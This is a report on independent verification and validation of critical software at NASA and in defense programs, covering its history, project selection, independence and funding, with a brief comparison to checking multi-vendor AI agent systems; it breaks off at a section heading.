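# Independent verification and validation in space and defense programs, and who could do it for AI agent systems built from several vendors' models

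## What independent verification and validation is, and where it came from

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) means that an organization other than the developer checks that a system works correctly and serves its users. Engineers apply it mostly to software whose failure could kill someone or destroy something expensive, such as a spacecraft or a weapon. NASA runs an IV&V program in Fairmont, West Virginia, and the US armed services have their own arrangements. Contracts and standards give the checking organization many titles, so this report calls any such organization an "independent checker."

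### Verification, validation and integration defects

Verification means checking that a product meets its written specification. Validation means checking that a product does what its users need in real conditions, even where the specification is wrong. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) traces "verification" to the Latin for truth and "validation" to the Latin for being worth something. It also says that working engineers had mostly stopped separating the two and treated them as a single effort to make sure software works. The distinction still matters because a product can pass one check and fail the other.

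In an invented example, a spacecraft's flight computer holds an engine valve open by sending "keep open" messages to a valve controller built by another company. In case the computer fails, the controller must close the valve whenever 100 milliseconds pass without a message. Its builder tests it with a simulated computer that sends a message every 50 milliseconds, and the valve stays open until the messages stop, then closes on time. The flight computer's specification calls for a message at least every 200 milliseconds, and its builder's tests confirm that it sends one every 150. Both units pass verification. When the spacecraft's builders connect them, the valve closes 100 milliseconds after each message and stays shut for 50 milliseconds until the next one opens it again. The engine burns two thirds of the time, and the spacecraft gets about two thirds of the planned push.

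That is an integration defect, a fault that appears only when the parts are combined, although each part may meet its own specification. Neither company broke a rule in its own documents, and further testing of either unit against its own specification would never expose the fault. Testing the assembled spacecraft would expose it if the testers knew to look for steady thrust.

Now suppose the companies notice the mismatch and settle on a timeout of 250 milliseconds. The assembled system passes every written test. But the flight computer takes 400 milliseconds to restart after a fault, so the valve closes during a restart, when the crew need the engine to keep burning. The documents are all consistent with each other, so only validation, which starts from what the crew need, would catch the error.

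Real cases are often more mundane. Greg Blaney, then the director of NASA's program, described one in an interview that NASA published around 2020. Three projects were building systems that would eventually have to work together, and each was assigning a different ID code to the same piece of data. The teams proposed translating between the codes later, with a spreadsheet or something similar. Blaney said he probably spent a year talking them out of it. He believed the common codes they adopted had reduced confusion, but he admitted he did not know how to measure that.

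Blaney reduced his program's work to asking whether the software will do what it is supposed to do, whether it will avoid doing what it is not supposed to do, and whether it will respond properly under adverse conditions. Specifications tend to cover the first question much more fully than the others. The valve that shuts during a restart is a failure under adverse conditions.

To answer such questions, a checker reads the developer's requirements, designs, code and test plans during development, and often runs its own tests. The National Research Council's committee separated checks on the development process, such as sitting in on design reviews and auditing tests, from checks on the product itself. It thought a large program needs both, because a team can follow every procedure and still produce bad software, and an exhaustive review of the product costs too much.

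### Why developers make poor judges of their own software

In *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), the NASA Office of Inspector General argued for a separate checker on the grounds that software developers have "an inherent conflict" in proving that their software works as intended. Part of the conflict is self-interest, because a defect found late loses the developer money and time and may embarrass a colleague. The National Research Council's committee observed that a checking team inside the developer's company works under "the pressures of corporate profit and expediency", and that peer pressure can delay bad news.

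The other part would remain even if everyone were perfectly honest. An engineer who misreads a requirement while writing the code will probably misread it the same way while writing the test. In the valve example, the testers simulated a computer that sent a message every 50 milliseconds because everyone in their company had that computer in mind. The committee therefore considered a fresh viewpoint critical for catching subtle errors that the developer's own tests and quality reviews miss.

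The argument against independence is that developers know their system better than any outsider does. The committee granted that an in-house checking team needs less time to learn the system and costs less. Air Force representatives told the committee that the farther a checker is from the daily work, the longer its findings take to reach the people who can act on them. NASA accepts these drawbacks on its critical software and requires the checker to be independent technically, managerially and financially. This means roughly that the checker chooses its own methods, does not answer to the manager of the development, and does not depend on the developer for money. In a January 1992 letter, NASA's headquarters safety office required the checker to be an organization that neither developed nor acquired the software.

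### From Challenger to Fairmont

NASA came to this position after the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. Software did not cause the accident, as Blaney pointed out, but it was taking over more of a spacecraft's functions. The presidential commission that investigated the accident reported in June 1986, and that year NASA responded to its recommendations by setting up a headquarters safety office, now the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance. Two years later, the National Research Council reviewed how the Shuttle program assessed risk and learned that the company that had developed the Shuttle's software had also verified and validated it. The Council recommended assigning independent verification and validation to organizations outside both the Shuttle program and the NASA centers directly involved in developing and operating the Shuttle. The NASA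 Office of Inspector General traces the agency's independent verification and validation program to these two reports.

By 1993 two outside contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, were checking the Shuttle's flight software, in addition to the checks that IBM and the other development contractors ran on their own code. Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent and turned to other parts only when the Shuttle program identified a pressing problem there. The two checkers were only partly separate from the developers, since they reported to NASA at the same level as the companies whose work they were checking. The National Research Council's committee noted that the Air Force and the Navy sometimes had the checker report to a group wholly outside the program.

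According to the committee's 1993 account, most critical defense projects had an independent checker. On the Navy's Trident ballistic missile submarine program, one naval laboratory developed the software and a separate one checked it. The Air Force representatives said that independent checkers had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. They also believed that having a capable checker gave developers a strong incentive to work carefully. The Air Force was describing its own practice, however, and the committee gave no figures to support these claims.

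Congress chose the location of NASA's program when an appropriations act of October 1991 required the agency to provide $10 million to West Virginia University for an independent verification and validation facility. In January 1992, NASA awarded the money as a grant to the university's nonprofit research corporation. NASA dates the founding of the program to 1993. Blaney remembered the building opening that year, but according to the inspector general's audit, it was completed in May 1994, at a total cost of $12 million. The two-story office building, which has about 45,000 square feet, has been named since 2019 after Katherine Johnson, the West Virginia-born mathematician whose calculations were used in the Apollo program.

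Under the grant, the research corporation was to own the finished building and pay to run it. In July 1993, after a university official wrote to two members of West Virginia's congressional delegation about the expense, NASA agreed to pay instead. By September 2013, NASA had spent about $82.8 million on operating and maintaining the building, including $993,000 for a new roof and the consultant who advised on it. The NASA Office of Inspector General concluded that NASA had never been legally required to pay, and that the payments left less money for checking software.

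The program is now administratively part of the Goddard Space Flight Center in Greenbelt, Maryland, which was already providing its administrative support at the time of the 2014 audit. The Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, not Goddard, guides the program's work.

### The program's present size

NASA's web page *Katherine Johnson IV&V Facility* listed more than 275 staff in September 2026, with Wes Deadrick as director. The number has stayed within a fairly narrow range. The 2014 audit counted 273, of whom 224 were contractors, and around 2020 Blaney cited 51 civil servants and 275 contractors.

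The reliance on contractors, more than four fifths of the staff in both counts, is changing. In an internal email of May 5, 2026, which NASA Watch published as *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026), Goddard's acting director told employees that the center would begin bringing mission-critical positions into the civil service, starting at Fairmont. NASA reported that 49 people at the facility took the oath as civil servants on August 10, including at least one engineer who had worked there as a contractor.

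The program's funding is less certain. Its budget rose from $39.9 million in fiscal year 2011 to $43.3 million in fiscal year 2024, an increase well below inflation. Of the $37.5 million that NASA spent in fiscal 2013, $12.3 million went to the facility and program operations rather than to checking. Beard (2025) reported in *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut* that the White House requested $13.8 million for fiscal 2026, under a third of the 2024 figure, with most of it reserved for software support to future Moon and Mars programs.

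Congress did not go along with the wider cut that figure came from. The program draws most of its money from an account called Safety, Security and Mission Services. The White House requested $2.118 billion for the account, but according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress provided $3.0 billion. How much of that reaches Fairmont depends on NASA's spending plan for the year. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) reported that the agency had not released one as of April 20, 2026. The last firm figure for the program is therefore the $43.3 million from 2024, which was less than 0.2% of NASA's budget that year. According to the same committee document, the White House's fiscal 2027 request for NASA as a whole is 23% below the level enacted for 2026.

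The program has used that money to work on the Shuttle, the International Space Station, the Hubble and James Webb telescopes and the Mars rovers. In fiscal 2014 it covered 13 projects. Its recent work centers on the return to the Moon. The NASA article of August 2026 mentions the Orion crew capsule, the Gateway station, the Human Landing System and a spacecraft called Space Reactor-1 Freedom. The program also sells its services. According to Blaney, about a quarter of its budget around 2020 came from outside customers, including the Department of Energy, and from NASA projects that paid for extra work. New York City had earlier hired the program to help with an upgrade of its 911 system because the city lacked staff who could judge its contractors' work.

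### AI agents from several vendors

An AI agent is software in which an AI model works toward a goal by choosing a step, carrying it out with a tool such as a web browser or a payment system, and using the result to choose the next one, without a person approving every step. In a multi-vendor agent system, AI models from different companies use tools and pass work to one another. A manufacturer might use one company's model to read incoming invoices, another's to match them with orders, and another's to release the payments. The integrator is the party that combines the parts and is responsible for the whole system. Here it could be the manufacturer or a contractor it hires.

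The valve defect has a close counterpart in such a system. Suppose the invoice model marks a bill "approved" when the sums add up, and the payment model treats "approved" as a manager's consent to pay. Each vendor can test its own model thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The integrator can see the combination, but it also developed it, so it has the conflict of interest that NASA's inspector general described. For the Shuttle, NASA had authority over all the contractors and could bring in outsiders to examine their code. A manufacturer that rents models from competing AI companies has no such authority over them, and it is unclear which organization, public or private, could do for its system what the checkers in Fairmont do for a spacecraft.

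## Choosing which systems get independent checking

A NASA project qualifies for independent checking mainly by its cost and importance, and the staff in Fairmont then decide which parts of its software to examine and how closely. The budget has not always covered every qualifying project, so NASA also has to decide which ones go without a check and how to record the risk.

### Which projects must have a checker

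The rule is requirement SWE-141 in NPR 7150.2, the agency's rulebook for software engineering. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a page of the handbook that accompanies the rulebook, gives the wording from revision D. Program managers must arrange independent checking for:

- Category 1 projects, which carry people, cost more than $1 billion over their life cycle, or involve significant radioactive material or a comparable hazard.
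- Category 2 projects whose payload NASA places in risk class A or B, the classes with the least tolerance for failure. Category 2 covers projects that cost between $250 million and $1 billion. It also covers cheaper ones that NASA gives high priority because of the mission's significance, new technology or international partners.
- Any other project that the head of a mission directorate selects. The mission directorates are the NASA divisions that run its missions.

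The dollar thresholds come from revision E of a separate set of project management rules. NASA (2024) has since issued revision F, so the thresholds may have changed.

The duty begins at Key Decision Point A, when NASA sets a project's preliminary baseline and judges whether it is feasible enough to keep funding. A project that skips this step should have a checker by its system requirements review. NASA wants the checker involved early because a mistake in a requirement costs much less to fix before anyone has written code based on it.

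The first two categories depend on money, crew and national importance, and hardly on the software. A cheap satellite with untried control software could easily fall outside both. The directorate heads can add such a project, and the handbook suggests they consider missions with experimental software designs, small missions with an unusually high profile, and joint missions with foreign agencies or companies.

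Until revision D, NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance held the power to add projects. A directorate head has more reason than a safety chief to worry about a mission's schedule and cost, and might use the power less often. Under NASA's *Tailoring IV&V project selections*, the safety chief still makes the final decision on any request to relax SWE-141, and can order checks on some projects that the standard criteria leave out.

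### The 2003 audit

A rule like this depends on someone knowing which projects exist. Under an earlier policy, the Fairmont facility was supposed to work with project managers to decide how much checking each project needed. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003), NASA had not given the facility a complete list of its software projects. The facility's staff tried to make their own by contacting NASA's centers and searching its websites for signs of software work, but their list was incomplete and inaccurate.

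The policy also did not cover the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. It applied there only to the extent specified in the contract, and it was not included. NASA managers told the auditors that amending the contract would not be prudent or cost-effective. They instead put the requirement in the next contract, which took effect in October 2003.

The auditors' main example was the Fluids and Combustion Facility, a $72 million laboratory for the International Space Station that NASA expected to host more than 100 experiments. Its managers assessed whether it needed independent checking only after the auditors raised the matter, and they concluded that it did. The audit showed that some projects had not followed the policy, but it did not show that their software was faulty. By 2014 the NASA Office of Inspector General judged that NASA was identifying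 and selecting projects appropriately. The office instead criticized the lack of checks on some projects that qualified for them.

### Ranking by impact and likelihood

NASA's inspector general described the agency's selection process in 2014. The Office of the Chief Engineer asked every NASA location what software it was developing, then picked out the projects most likely to fail and with the worst consequences if they did. A board of advisers, led by the safety chief and including a representative of each mission directorate, recommended which of those projects should get funding for independent checking.

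NASA's *IV&V Project Execution Plan* sets out two rounds in which the checkers apply much the same two measures inside each project. They first score each capability that the mission needs to succeed, such as reaching orbit, and then score the pieces of software that provide those capabilities. Every item gets an impact score, a likelihood score and a combined risk score. NASA (2014) defined impact as the effect of a problem and likelihood as the potential for errors to exist, and plotted both on a scale from 1 to 5. A high likelihood score therefore means that the software probably contains mistakes, not that the mission will probably fail.

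NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) leaves the scoring rules to a separate process document, S3106. The handbook explains only that analysts judge each capability against categories of risk. The scores in the following example, and the rule of multiplying them, are therefore invented.

Take the crewed spacecraft with the faulty engine valve, and suppose that its checkers score three capabilities:

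| Capability | Impact | Likelihood | Impact × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock with a space station | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Fire the engine to leave orbit | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Send science data to Earth | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Docking ranks first by one point. Many engineers would object, since a failed docking may only send the crew home early, while a failed engine could strand them. The order depends on how the likelihood and impact scores are combined. In NASA's *Guidelines for Risk Management* (2017), which covers handling known risks, not selecting software, the priority score comes from cross-referencing likelihood and consequence. A table like that can rank any item with an impact of 5 above any item with an impact of 4, which would put the engine first. The choice of method matters most when the checkers can examine only one of the two.

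Suppose they choose the engine and go on to the second round. The flight computer's restart code is new and complicated, so it gets an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 4, for a score of 20. The valve controller has flown before and gets 5 and 2, for 10. The crew's fuel display gets 3 and 2, for 6. The restart code is the right place to begin, because the long restart shut the valve when the crew needed thrust.

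The ranking does less well on the other fault, in which the controller expected messages more often than the flight computer sent them. Because that fault lay between two pieces of software, neither piece's own score would reveal it. The valve controller's low score is also questionable because code that worked on one spacecraft may rest on assumptions that are false on the next. NASA partly allows for both problems by telling checkers to give priority to interfaces and reused software, along with safety-critical functions and known security weaknesses. It also has them review what earlier checks found on similar missions, to keep faults from passing from one project to the next.

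Security needs a different likelihood score because attackers look for mistakes on purpose. Under the 2023 framework, analysts should consider whether an attacker could reach the weakness, exploit it and affect the mission significantly. They should also consider how capable the attacker is and how much of the necessary information is exposed. A flaw that no attacker can reach may rank below a less serious one on an open radio link.

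All of these scores are judgments made early in a project, when there may be little code to examine. NASA has its checkers repeat both rounds as they learn more and revise their plans to match.

### How deeply to check

Even on a project that gets a checker, most of the software may receive little independent attention. According to NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, the developer's team is orders of magnitude larger than the checker's. Under the agency's software assurance standard, the checker and the project are supposed to balance the risks against the available resources, since nobody can independently check every aspect of a project's software. The standard's term for the result is "appropriate assurance".

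The 2014 NASA slides lay out four methods, in order of increasing rigor:

- In manual analysis, experts inspect the documents or code and record the problems they find.
- In static analysis, they use software tools to study the structure and content of the code, and they also record how much of it they covered.
- In dynamic analysis, they run the software and evaluate what it does.
- In formal analysis, they use mathematics to prove that a critical property holds or does not.

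The methods differ in what they allow a checker to conclude. A manual inspection produces a list of problems, and a short list could mean either that the software is good or that the inspectors missed something. Dynamic analysis also produces evidence of what works and where its limits are. According to NASA's slides, a life-sustaining subsystem would warrant clear evidence of whether the software will operate safely, while a data-management subsystem may need less. In the slides' example, one subsystem gets no independent checking, a second gets static analysis and a third gets dynamic analysis.

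For the invented spacecraft, the developer could check the fuel display, while independent checkers use static analysis on the valve controller and dynamic analysis on the restart code. To test the restart code, they would restart a simulated flight computer during an engine burn and watch the valve.

A checker with too little time can examine fewer functions, or examine some of them less closely. Independent checking of the Shuttle's software went from 15 functions to six, and each received a limited, focused or comprehensive review. Checking fewer functions gives the checkers time to understand each one, but it leaves the others entirely to the developer's own tests.

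NASA records such choices in a plan for each project. The plan states which software gets which analysis, and which of the standard's requirements the checkers will apply in full, in part or not at all. It also states what the checkers expect to gain and lose by these choices. They write the plan and negotiate it with the project, and a safety official outside the project must agree to it. A project manager can see from the plan that, for example, no independent checker will look at the fuel display, and can order more testing of it.

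### When the money runs out

For fiscal 2014, NASA's advisory board identified 17 projects for independent checking. The President's request of $31.3 million would have paid for nine of them. Congress provided $39.1 million, and the extra $7.8 million paid for four more, at an average of about $2 million each. They were the OSIRIS-REx asteroid mission, the InSight Mars lander, a solar probe, and an upgrade to the ground stations for NASA's communications satellites. One of the 13 funded projects, the planet-hunting telescope TESS, received money only for a study of how much checking it should have.

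The four projects left out were satellites to measure soil moisture, ice and the Earth's gravity, and a communications satellite called TDRS-L. NASA planned to request only $31 million a year from 2015 through 2018, about the sum that would have covered nine projects in 2014.

The inspector general used TDRS-K to show what can happen when a project's independent checking is not funded. TDRS-K is another of the tracking and data relay satellites, which pass signals between the ground and spacecraft in low orbits. In 2009 NASA identified the satellite's software as a candidate for independent checking, but there was not enough money. The project's managers ordered extra verification and validation, although no rule required it. The people who did the work had technical independence from the developer, but not managerial or financial independence.

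After launch, the flight software let noise from a gyro, the instrument that tells a spacecraft which way it is pointing, interfere with the satellite's orbit operations. The satellite had trouble reaching the proper orbit, and ground controllers had to send up a software change to fix the problem.

The inspector general acknowledged that there was "no certainty" that the Fairmont program would have found and corrected the fault before launch. The auditors confirmed that the program had listed "achieving orbit" as a high-risk capability and could have examined the software that controlled the gyro. The program had therefore identified the right area, but a more independent team might still have missed the noise problem, as the extra testing did. TDRS-K is also a single case, chosen by auditors who wanted NASA to check more projects, and engineers could repair the fault from the ground.

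The auditors criticized NASA more firmly for keeping poor records. No rule required the project to note in a risk database that its software had not been independently checked, and the project did not record the gyro fault there either. The next team to build a satellite with a novel gyro system would have had no easy way to learn about the fault.

In January 2013, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside specialists that reports to NASA and Congress, recommended that NASA define how critical software must be to require independent checking. It also recommended a formal waiver process for software that should be checked but isn't. A waiver is a recorded decision to go ahead without a required check. The panel wanted NASA to document its reasons for accepting this risk, as it would for any other.

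NASA issued new guidance in December 2013, but the inspector general considered it only a partial answer because it did not explicitly require projects to document why they were accepting the risk. NASA agreed to add that requirement to the waiver process by the end of June 2015.

Under the handbook's current guidance, a project that meets the SWE-141 criteria but gets no money from the Fairmont program must either pay for independent checking or obtain a waiver. To get a waiver, its managers must explain how critical the software is, what they would leave unchecked and how they would reduce the resulting risk. The advisory board reviews the request before the safety chief decides. Paying for the checking can give the project a say over its checker's budget, but under SWE-141's guidance the development organization must not control that budget.

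## Keeping the checker independent of the developer

A developer can influence its checker by lending it tools and assumptions, by having a say in what it examines and who hears about the results, or by controlling its budget. NASA therefore asks for technical, managerial and financial independence. A checker can have one kind without the others, as the extra testers on TDRS-K did, so each kind needs its own test.

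### The three kinds of independence

Technical independence means that the checkers had no part in developing the system, work out for themselves what it should do, and choose their own methods, tools and targets. They are independent enough if they would notice a mistake that the developers made in the system and repeated in their tests.

A shared tool can hide the same error from both the developer and the checkers. Checkers who borrowed the valve builder's simulated flight computer would see the valve pass, just as the builder did. The National Research Council's committee wanted checkers to have their own tools, but accepted that building a second simulator or compiler is often impractical. In that case, it wanted the checkers to test the shared tool before relying on it. In the valve example, they would compare the simulated messages with those from the real flight computer and find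 the mismatch.

Managerial independence means that the checker reports to someone other than the development manager. The test is whether that manager could block, delay or soften a finding. Under NASA's software assurance standard, the checkers give their findings to both the developer and the program's managers, and the developer cannot insist on approving them first. The committee wanted both groups to receive the findings at the same time.

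NASA and the committee also count the choice of targets, methods and schedule as part of managerial independence. This overlap is useful because a manager who cannot suppress a finding about the flight computer's restart code could still prevent it by steering the checkers away from that code.

Financial independence means that the developer does not control the checker's budget. One test is whether the checker would keep its money if the development ran over cost. The committee worried that managers would divert the funds, or use the threat of doing so to make a checker less persistent. NASA requires that a group separate from the developer, though not necessarily the checker itself, control the budget, and that the checker have enough money to finish the work.

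### Five arrangements and what each gives up

Few programs fully achieve all three kinds of independence. The committee described four common arrangements in 1993. IEEE 1012, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for verification and validation, uses the same four names and adds a fifth, "integrated."

| Form | Who does the checking | Independence given up |
|---|---|---|
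| Classical | An outside company or a separate part of the customer's organization, reporting to people who are not developing the system | None |
| Modified | A separate company that takes its direction and money from the same office as the developers | Financial, and some technical and managerial |
| Integrated | Checkers with their own management and budget, who work beside the developers | Some technical |
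| Internal | A team in the developer's company, under a different manager | Financial, most managerial and some technical |
| Embedded | A team in the development group, under the same manager | All three |

The committee associated the classical form with systems whose failure could kill people, lose a mission or cost a great deal. Its main drawback is delay, and the checkers usually keep in close touch with the developers to reduce it.

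The modified form is common on large programs, where an integrator manages both the development and the checking. The checker's contract gives it some protection, but the office that receives its findings is also responsible for the schedule, and a serious finding may delay delivery.

Integrated checkers comment on drafts and join the developers' reviews, so the developers hear about mistakes while they are still cheap to fix. But the checkers may gradually come to see the design as its developers do.

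An internal team already knows the system, but it shares the company's habits, and the committee thought it especially likely to miss what the developers had missed. An embedded team uses the developers' checklists and attends the same meetings. It gives the quickest feedback, but its independence depends entirely on its members' character, and the committee warned that it might end up "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions".

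On some contracts, NASA lets the developer hire the checker. The checker is a separate company, but it isn't financially independent because the developer pays it. NASA therefore sets up a second team to monitor the checker. This team reads the checker's plan, sits in on its meetings with the developer, and tells NASA whether the checking is being done and whether the findings reach the people who need them. It usually leaves the technical analysis of the software to the checker.

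The developer may limit the second team's access by asking it not to contact the checker directly, or by excluding it from the meetings where the two sides argue, which would probably be the most revealing ones. NASA's handbook warns that the agency can be locked out unless the contract specifically covers information sharing. Even a requirement to share results with "stakeholders" may fail if the contract doesn't say who they are.

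### Who directs, funds and staffs the Fairmont program

NASA intends its own program to pass all three tests. According to NASA's *IV&V Organization*, whose organization chart dates from September 2025, the program's director reports directly to the chief of safety and mission assurance and depends on Goddard only for administration. According to NASA Watch, Bryan O'Connor used this authority as safety chief when he arrived unexpectedly in Fairmont and immediately relieved the program's head, Butch Caffall, of his duties.

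The arrangement became less clear in May 2026. In *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, a letter to NASA's workforce about a reorganization, Isaacman (2026) listed the facility as "reporting to the GSFC Director", the head of Goddard, and did not mention the safety chief's role there. He may only have been restating the administrative reporting line, since the facility already reported directly to Goddard's director for administrative purposes.

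The difference matters because Goddard develops spacecraft. It led the work on the James Webb telescope, whose software the Fairmont program checked. If Goddard's director controls only offices and hiring, a Goddard project has no formal way to hold back a finding. If the director also supervises the technical work, the program fails the managerial test whenever it checks a Goddard mission.

Reporting lines are more separate above Goddard. Center directors report to the associate administrator, while the mission directorates report to the administrator (NASA, 2026). Isaacman also asked for recommendations on strengthening NASA's technical authorities, the officials who can challenge a project on engineering or safety grounds. He wanted these authorities to stay independent but be better integrated, and he did not say what that would mean for Fairmont.

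The program does better on the financial test. Most of its money comes from an agency-wide account, so a project that overspends cannot take that money to cover its overrun. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, Congress also required NASA to give the program at least $39.1 million in fiscal 2014. Around 2020, roughly a quarter of the budget came from paying customers. That money is less secure, because a project that buys extra checking can stop buying it.

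Isaacman's financial plans could strengthen or weaken Fairmont's independence. He wanted NASA's centers to have enough money to sustain their critical capabilities whatever missions they were working on, which would help keep a checker from depending on any single project. But he also ordered a review of how NASA funds those capabilities, aimed at aligning centers more closely with the mission directorates they support. Those directorates run the projects that Fairmont examines, so if they came to control the money for checking, they would have the influence that financial independence is meant to prevent.

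### Contractors and civil servants

In 2014 contractors did most of the work, and many were not in Fairmont. The NASA Office of Inspector General counted 224 contractors, 44 civil servants and five university employees. About 144 of the contractors worked in a rented building near the main one, and another 22 worked at NASA's Goddard, Johnson, Kennedy and Marshall centers, closer to the people developing and launching spacecraft than to their own program's director.

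A contractor hired as a checker can be separate from the developer in every way that matters, and the Navy and NASA have both used outside companies or laboratories for this work. But unlike a civil servant, a contractor has to win its next contract and may also hope to sell NASA development work.

NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026) reports 51 new employees hired under the August conversion, two more than took the oath at the ceremony. If the program had about as many civil servants before the conversion as it did around 2020, it would now have roughly 100 out of more than 275 people, and contractors would still be the majority.

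The conversion gives these people a more permanent employer, so NASA is less likely to lose their knowledge when a contract ends. Isaacman aimed it at staff who had worked only for NASA for years and whose jobs were central to its missions. He argued that contracting adds layers of management and other barriers, and claimed that the first conversions across the agency were saving more than $100 million a year.

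The conversion did not change who directs the program, which software it examines or which account pays for it, but it moved the new employees into NASA, the agency that buys the software. Under the headquarters safety office's 1992 rule, the checker cannot be the organization that acquired the software. The new arrangement meets that rule only if "acquirer" means the project office and not NASA as a whole.

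Goddard also carried out the hiring. Its acting director told staff, in an email that NASA Watch published, that Goddard had received approval for the plan and would soon advertise the jobs. More of the program's staff have therefore been hired through a process run by Goddard, even if the safety chief directs their work. Wes Deadrick, the program's director, said initiatives like this helped it continue to provide independent expertise, which is plausible for the expertise but less clear for the independence.

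### The building's hold on the budget

A checker can be funded independently of the developer and still have little control over its own budget. In fiscal 2013, the Fairmont program spent about a third of its money on operations, including upkeep of a building on which NASA had by then spent $82.8 million. The NASA Office of Inspector General compared that building with the rented one nearby.

That year NASA spent $3.41 million to operate and maintain the original building, where only about 47 of the program's people worked in May 2014. It spent $556,128 to rent space in the other building, where about 144 worked.

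The university's research corporation, which owned the original building, also bought goods and services for the program and added 26% to cover its indirect costs. On six purchases the auditors examined, the markup raised the total from $212,820 to $268,152. One was a $10,930 order from Honey Baked Ham for a students' event, which cost NASA $13,772 after the markup.

Program officials tried to negotiate lower costs, which they estimated would save about $2.6 million over five years. A university official told the auditors that the university was not interested, that it neither lost nor gained by having NASA in the building, and that it did not mind whether NASA stayed.

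The auditors estimated that moving everyone into the rented building would save about $8.1 million over four years, and that moving the civil servants to Goddard would save about $9.7 million. The Goddard estimate left out higher pay in that area, which they put at up to $2.3 million, so the rented building could be the cheaper choice. It would also have kept the civil servants off the campus of a center that develops spacecraft.

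NASA agreed to compare the options by the end of 2014, and the program still operates from the original facility. Security, computers, vehicles and other items that the program would have needed in either building were expected to cost $3.77 million in fiscal 2014.

Fixed costs do the most damage when a budget falls. Under the plans that program officials gave the auditors, total funding would drop by $8.1 million between fiscal 2014 and 2015, with $6.8 million coming from checking and only $1.3 million from operations. By 2018 operations would take 42% of the budget. Developers played no part in this, so the program would still pass the financial test, but it could check far less software.

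### The Shuttle's checkers

The tests give a different result for Intermetrics and its subcontractor Smith Advanced Technologies, which checked the Shuttle's flight software in the early 1990s. They were fairly independent technically. The National Research Council's committee reported that Intermetrics had bought or developed its own tools for the Shuttle's code, including some that traced dependencies between pieces of data and compared versions of the code.

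Managerially they were only partly independent, since they reported at the same level as the developers.

The Shuttle's outside checkers were not financially independent, because the Shuttle program office paid for them and could end their work. In May 1988, NASA expanded an existing contract with Intermetrics after the National Research Council and a House committee called for outside checking. In 1991, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended putting the checker outside the program office's control. By 1992, the contract supported 24 people, down from 40 originally, at about $3.2 million a year, and the program office planned to end it by that October.

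Johnson Space Center's safety office had a related weakness. It was managerially independent because it reported to the center's director and not to the Shuttle program, but National Research Council members found that the Shuttle program funded part of its checking.

In 1992 the program office asked the committee whether NASA still needed outside checkers. The office acknowledged that their work had been valuable and said it would keep a strong program if money were not a constraint. But it saw a case for ending the contract, because it thought the software and the developers' own checks had matured enough to do without outsiders and the money might do more good elsewhere.

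### The committee's argument

The committee advised NASA in July 1992 to keep the independent checkers, and reprinted that advice with its final report in 1993. IBM wrote the Shuttle's main flight software, Rockwell wrote the backup, and Rocketdyne wrote the software that controlled the engines. The committee reasoned that each company concentrated on its own part, so an error in how two parts worked together might be nobody's responsibility. Intermetrics had examined how the main and backup software worked together and found potentially serious errors that the other checks had missed.

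The National Research Council's committee also doubted that the software was mature. NASA was still changing it about once a year, and the two latest updates altered 4.7% and 5.4% of the code, more than any earlier update listed. Many of the original developers had moved to other projects, and the committee expected newer programs to draw away more. It therefore thought that the risk of a software accident could rise as the software aged. A separate group that kept its own expertise would make up for some of the knowledge lost when developers left.

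The committee's third concern was that the Shuttle's teams might agree too easily. It admired how openly they worked together, but thought that a team used to reaching consensus might play down an awkward objection. People might also stop looking for a better solution if the customer proposed the first one. The committee had found no case of either on the Shuttle, so this argument rests on a judgment about risk and is weaker than the one based on errors that Intermetrics had found.

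The committee considered cost last. NASA spent well over $100 million a year on the flight software, and the checkers added at most about 3% to that. The committee did not believe that anyone could calculate the risk of a software accident accurately enough to settle the matter. It gave more weight to the potentially catastrophic errors that the checkers had caught after the developers' checks missed them.

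IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall center, which oversaw the engine software, objected to the committee's statement that the development process was inadequate without independent checking. Each argued that the evidence did not support this for its own part of the work. The committee replied that it had been describing the whole process, and complained of a "parochial attitude" in which each organization looked after its own interests. The objections may have been fair to each organization's work, but they also fit the committee's point that nobody inside the program was responsible for the gaps.

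NASA had asked the committee to consider only whether the function was needed, without judging Intermetrics or Smith Advanced Technologies. The committee admitted that this was hard, since its case depended partly on how good the two companies were. It also recommended keeping the arrangement, despite its weak financial independence, because ending it looked worse.

### What distance costs

The first argument against more separation is that the checker would know less about the software. IBM told the National Research Council's committee that new employees needed at least two years to understand the Shuttle's flight software adequately. IBM had 153 people on the software with an average of 13 years' experience of it, or nearly 2,000 years combined. Intermetrics, the checker, had 24 people with an average of 6.7 years, or about 160 years combined. A checker more separate from IBM, or one that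 NASA replaced more often, would have had even less experience.

For the same reason, the committee opposed transferring the work to NASA's own safety offices. Those offices were more independent of the developers on paper, but they lacked the people and tools. Under its plan, Johnson's safety office would have checked whether the developers followed their procedures but would not have examined the software itself. The committee wanted to keep the contractors until any replacement was equally skilled.

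Separating the checkers from the developers can also reduce cooperation between them. Intermetrics took part in the board that made the final decisions on software changes, and it talked routinely with the developers. NASA staff and the development contractors told the committee that these contacts had uncovered or prevented errors beyond those in the checkers' formal reports. The committee thought the exchange between the two teams was the most valuable part of verification and validation.

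It accepted that such closeness exposed the checkers to the peer pressure it had warned about, but believed that their explicit duty to question the group's decisions would keep them independent enough. The Shuttle's checkers also depended on the program for money, however, and a checker with secure funding could probably work more closely with the developers than they could and still stay independent.

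NASA's current standard likewise keeps the developer out of the checkers' decisions but allows contact between the two teams. The checkers take part in project reviews and ongoing technical meetings. The project's managers and engineers may monitor the checkers' plans, review their source data and audit their methods. A developer can therefore see a finding early and dispute it with evidence, but cannot prevent the program's managers from learning of it.

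## How defense programs arrange independent checking

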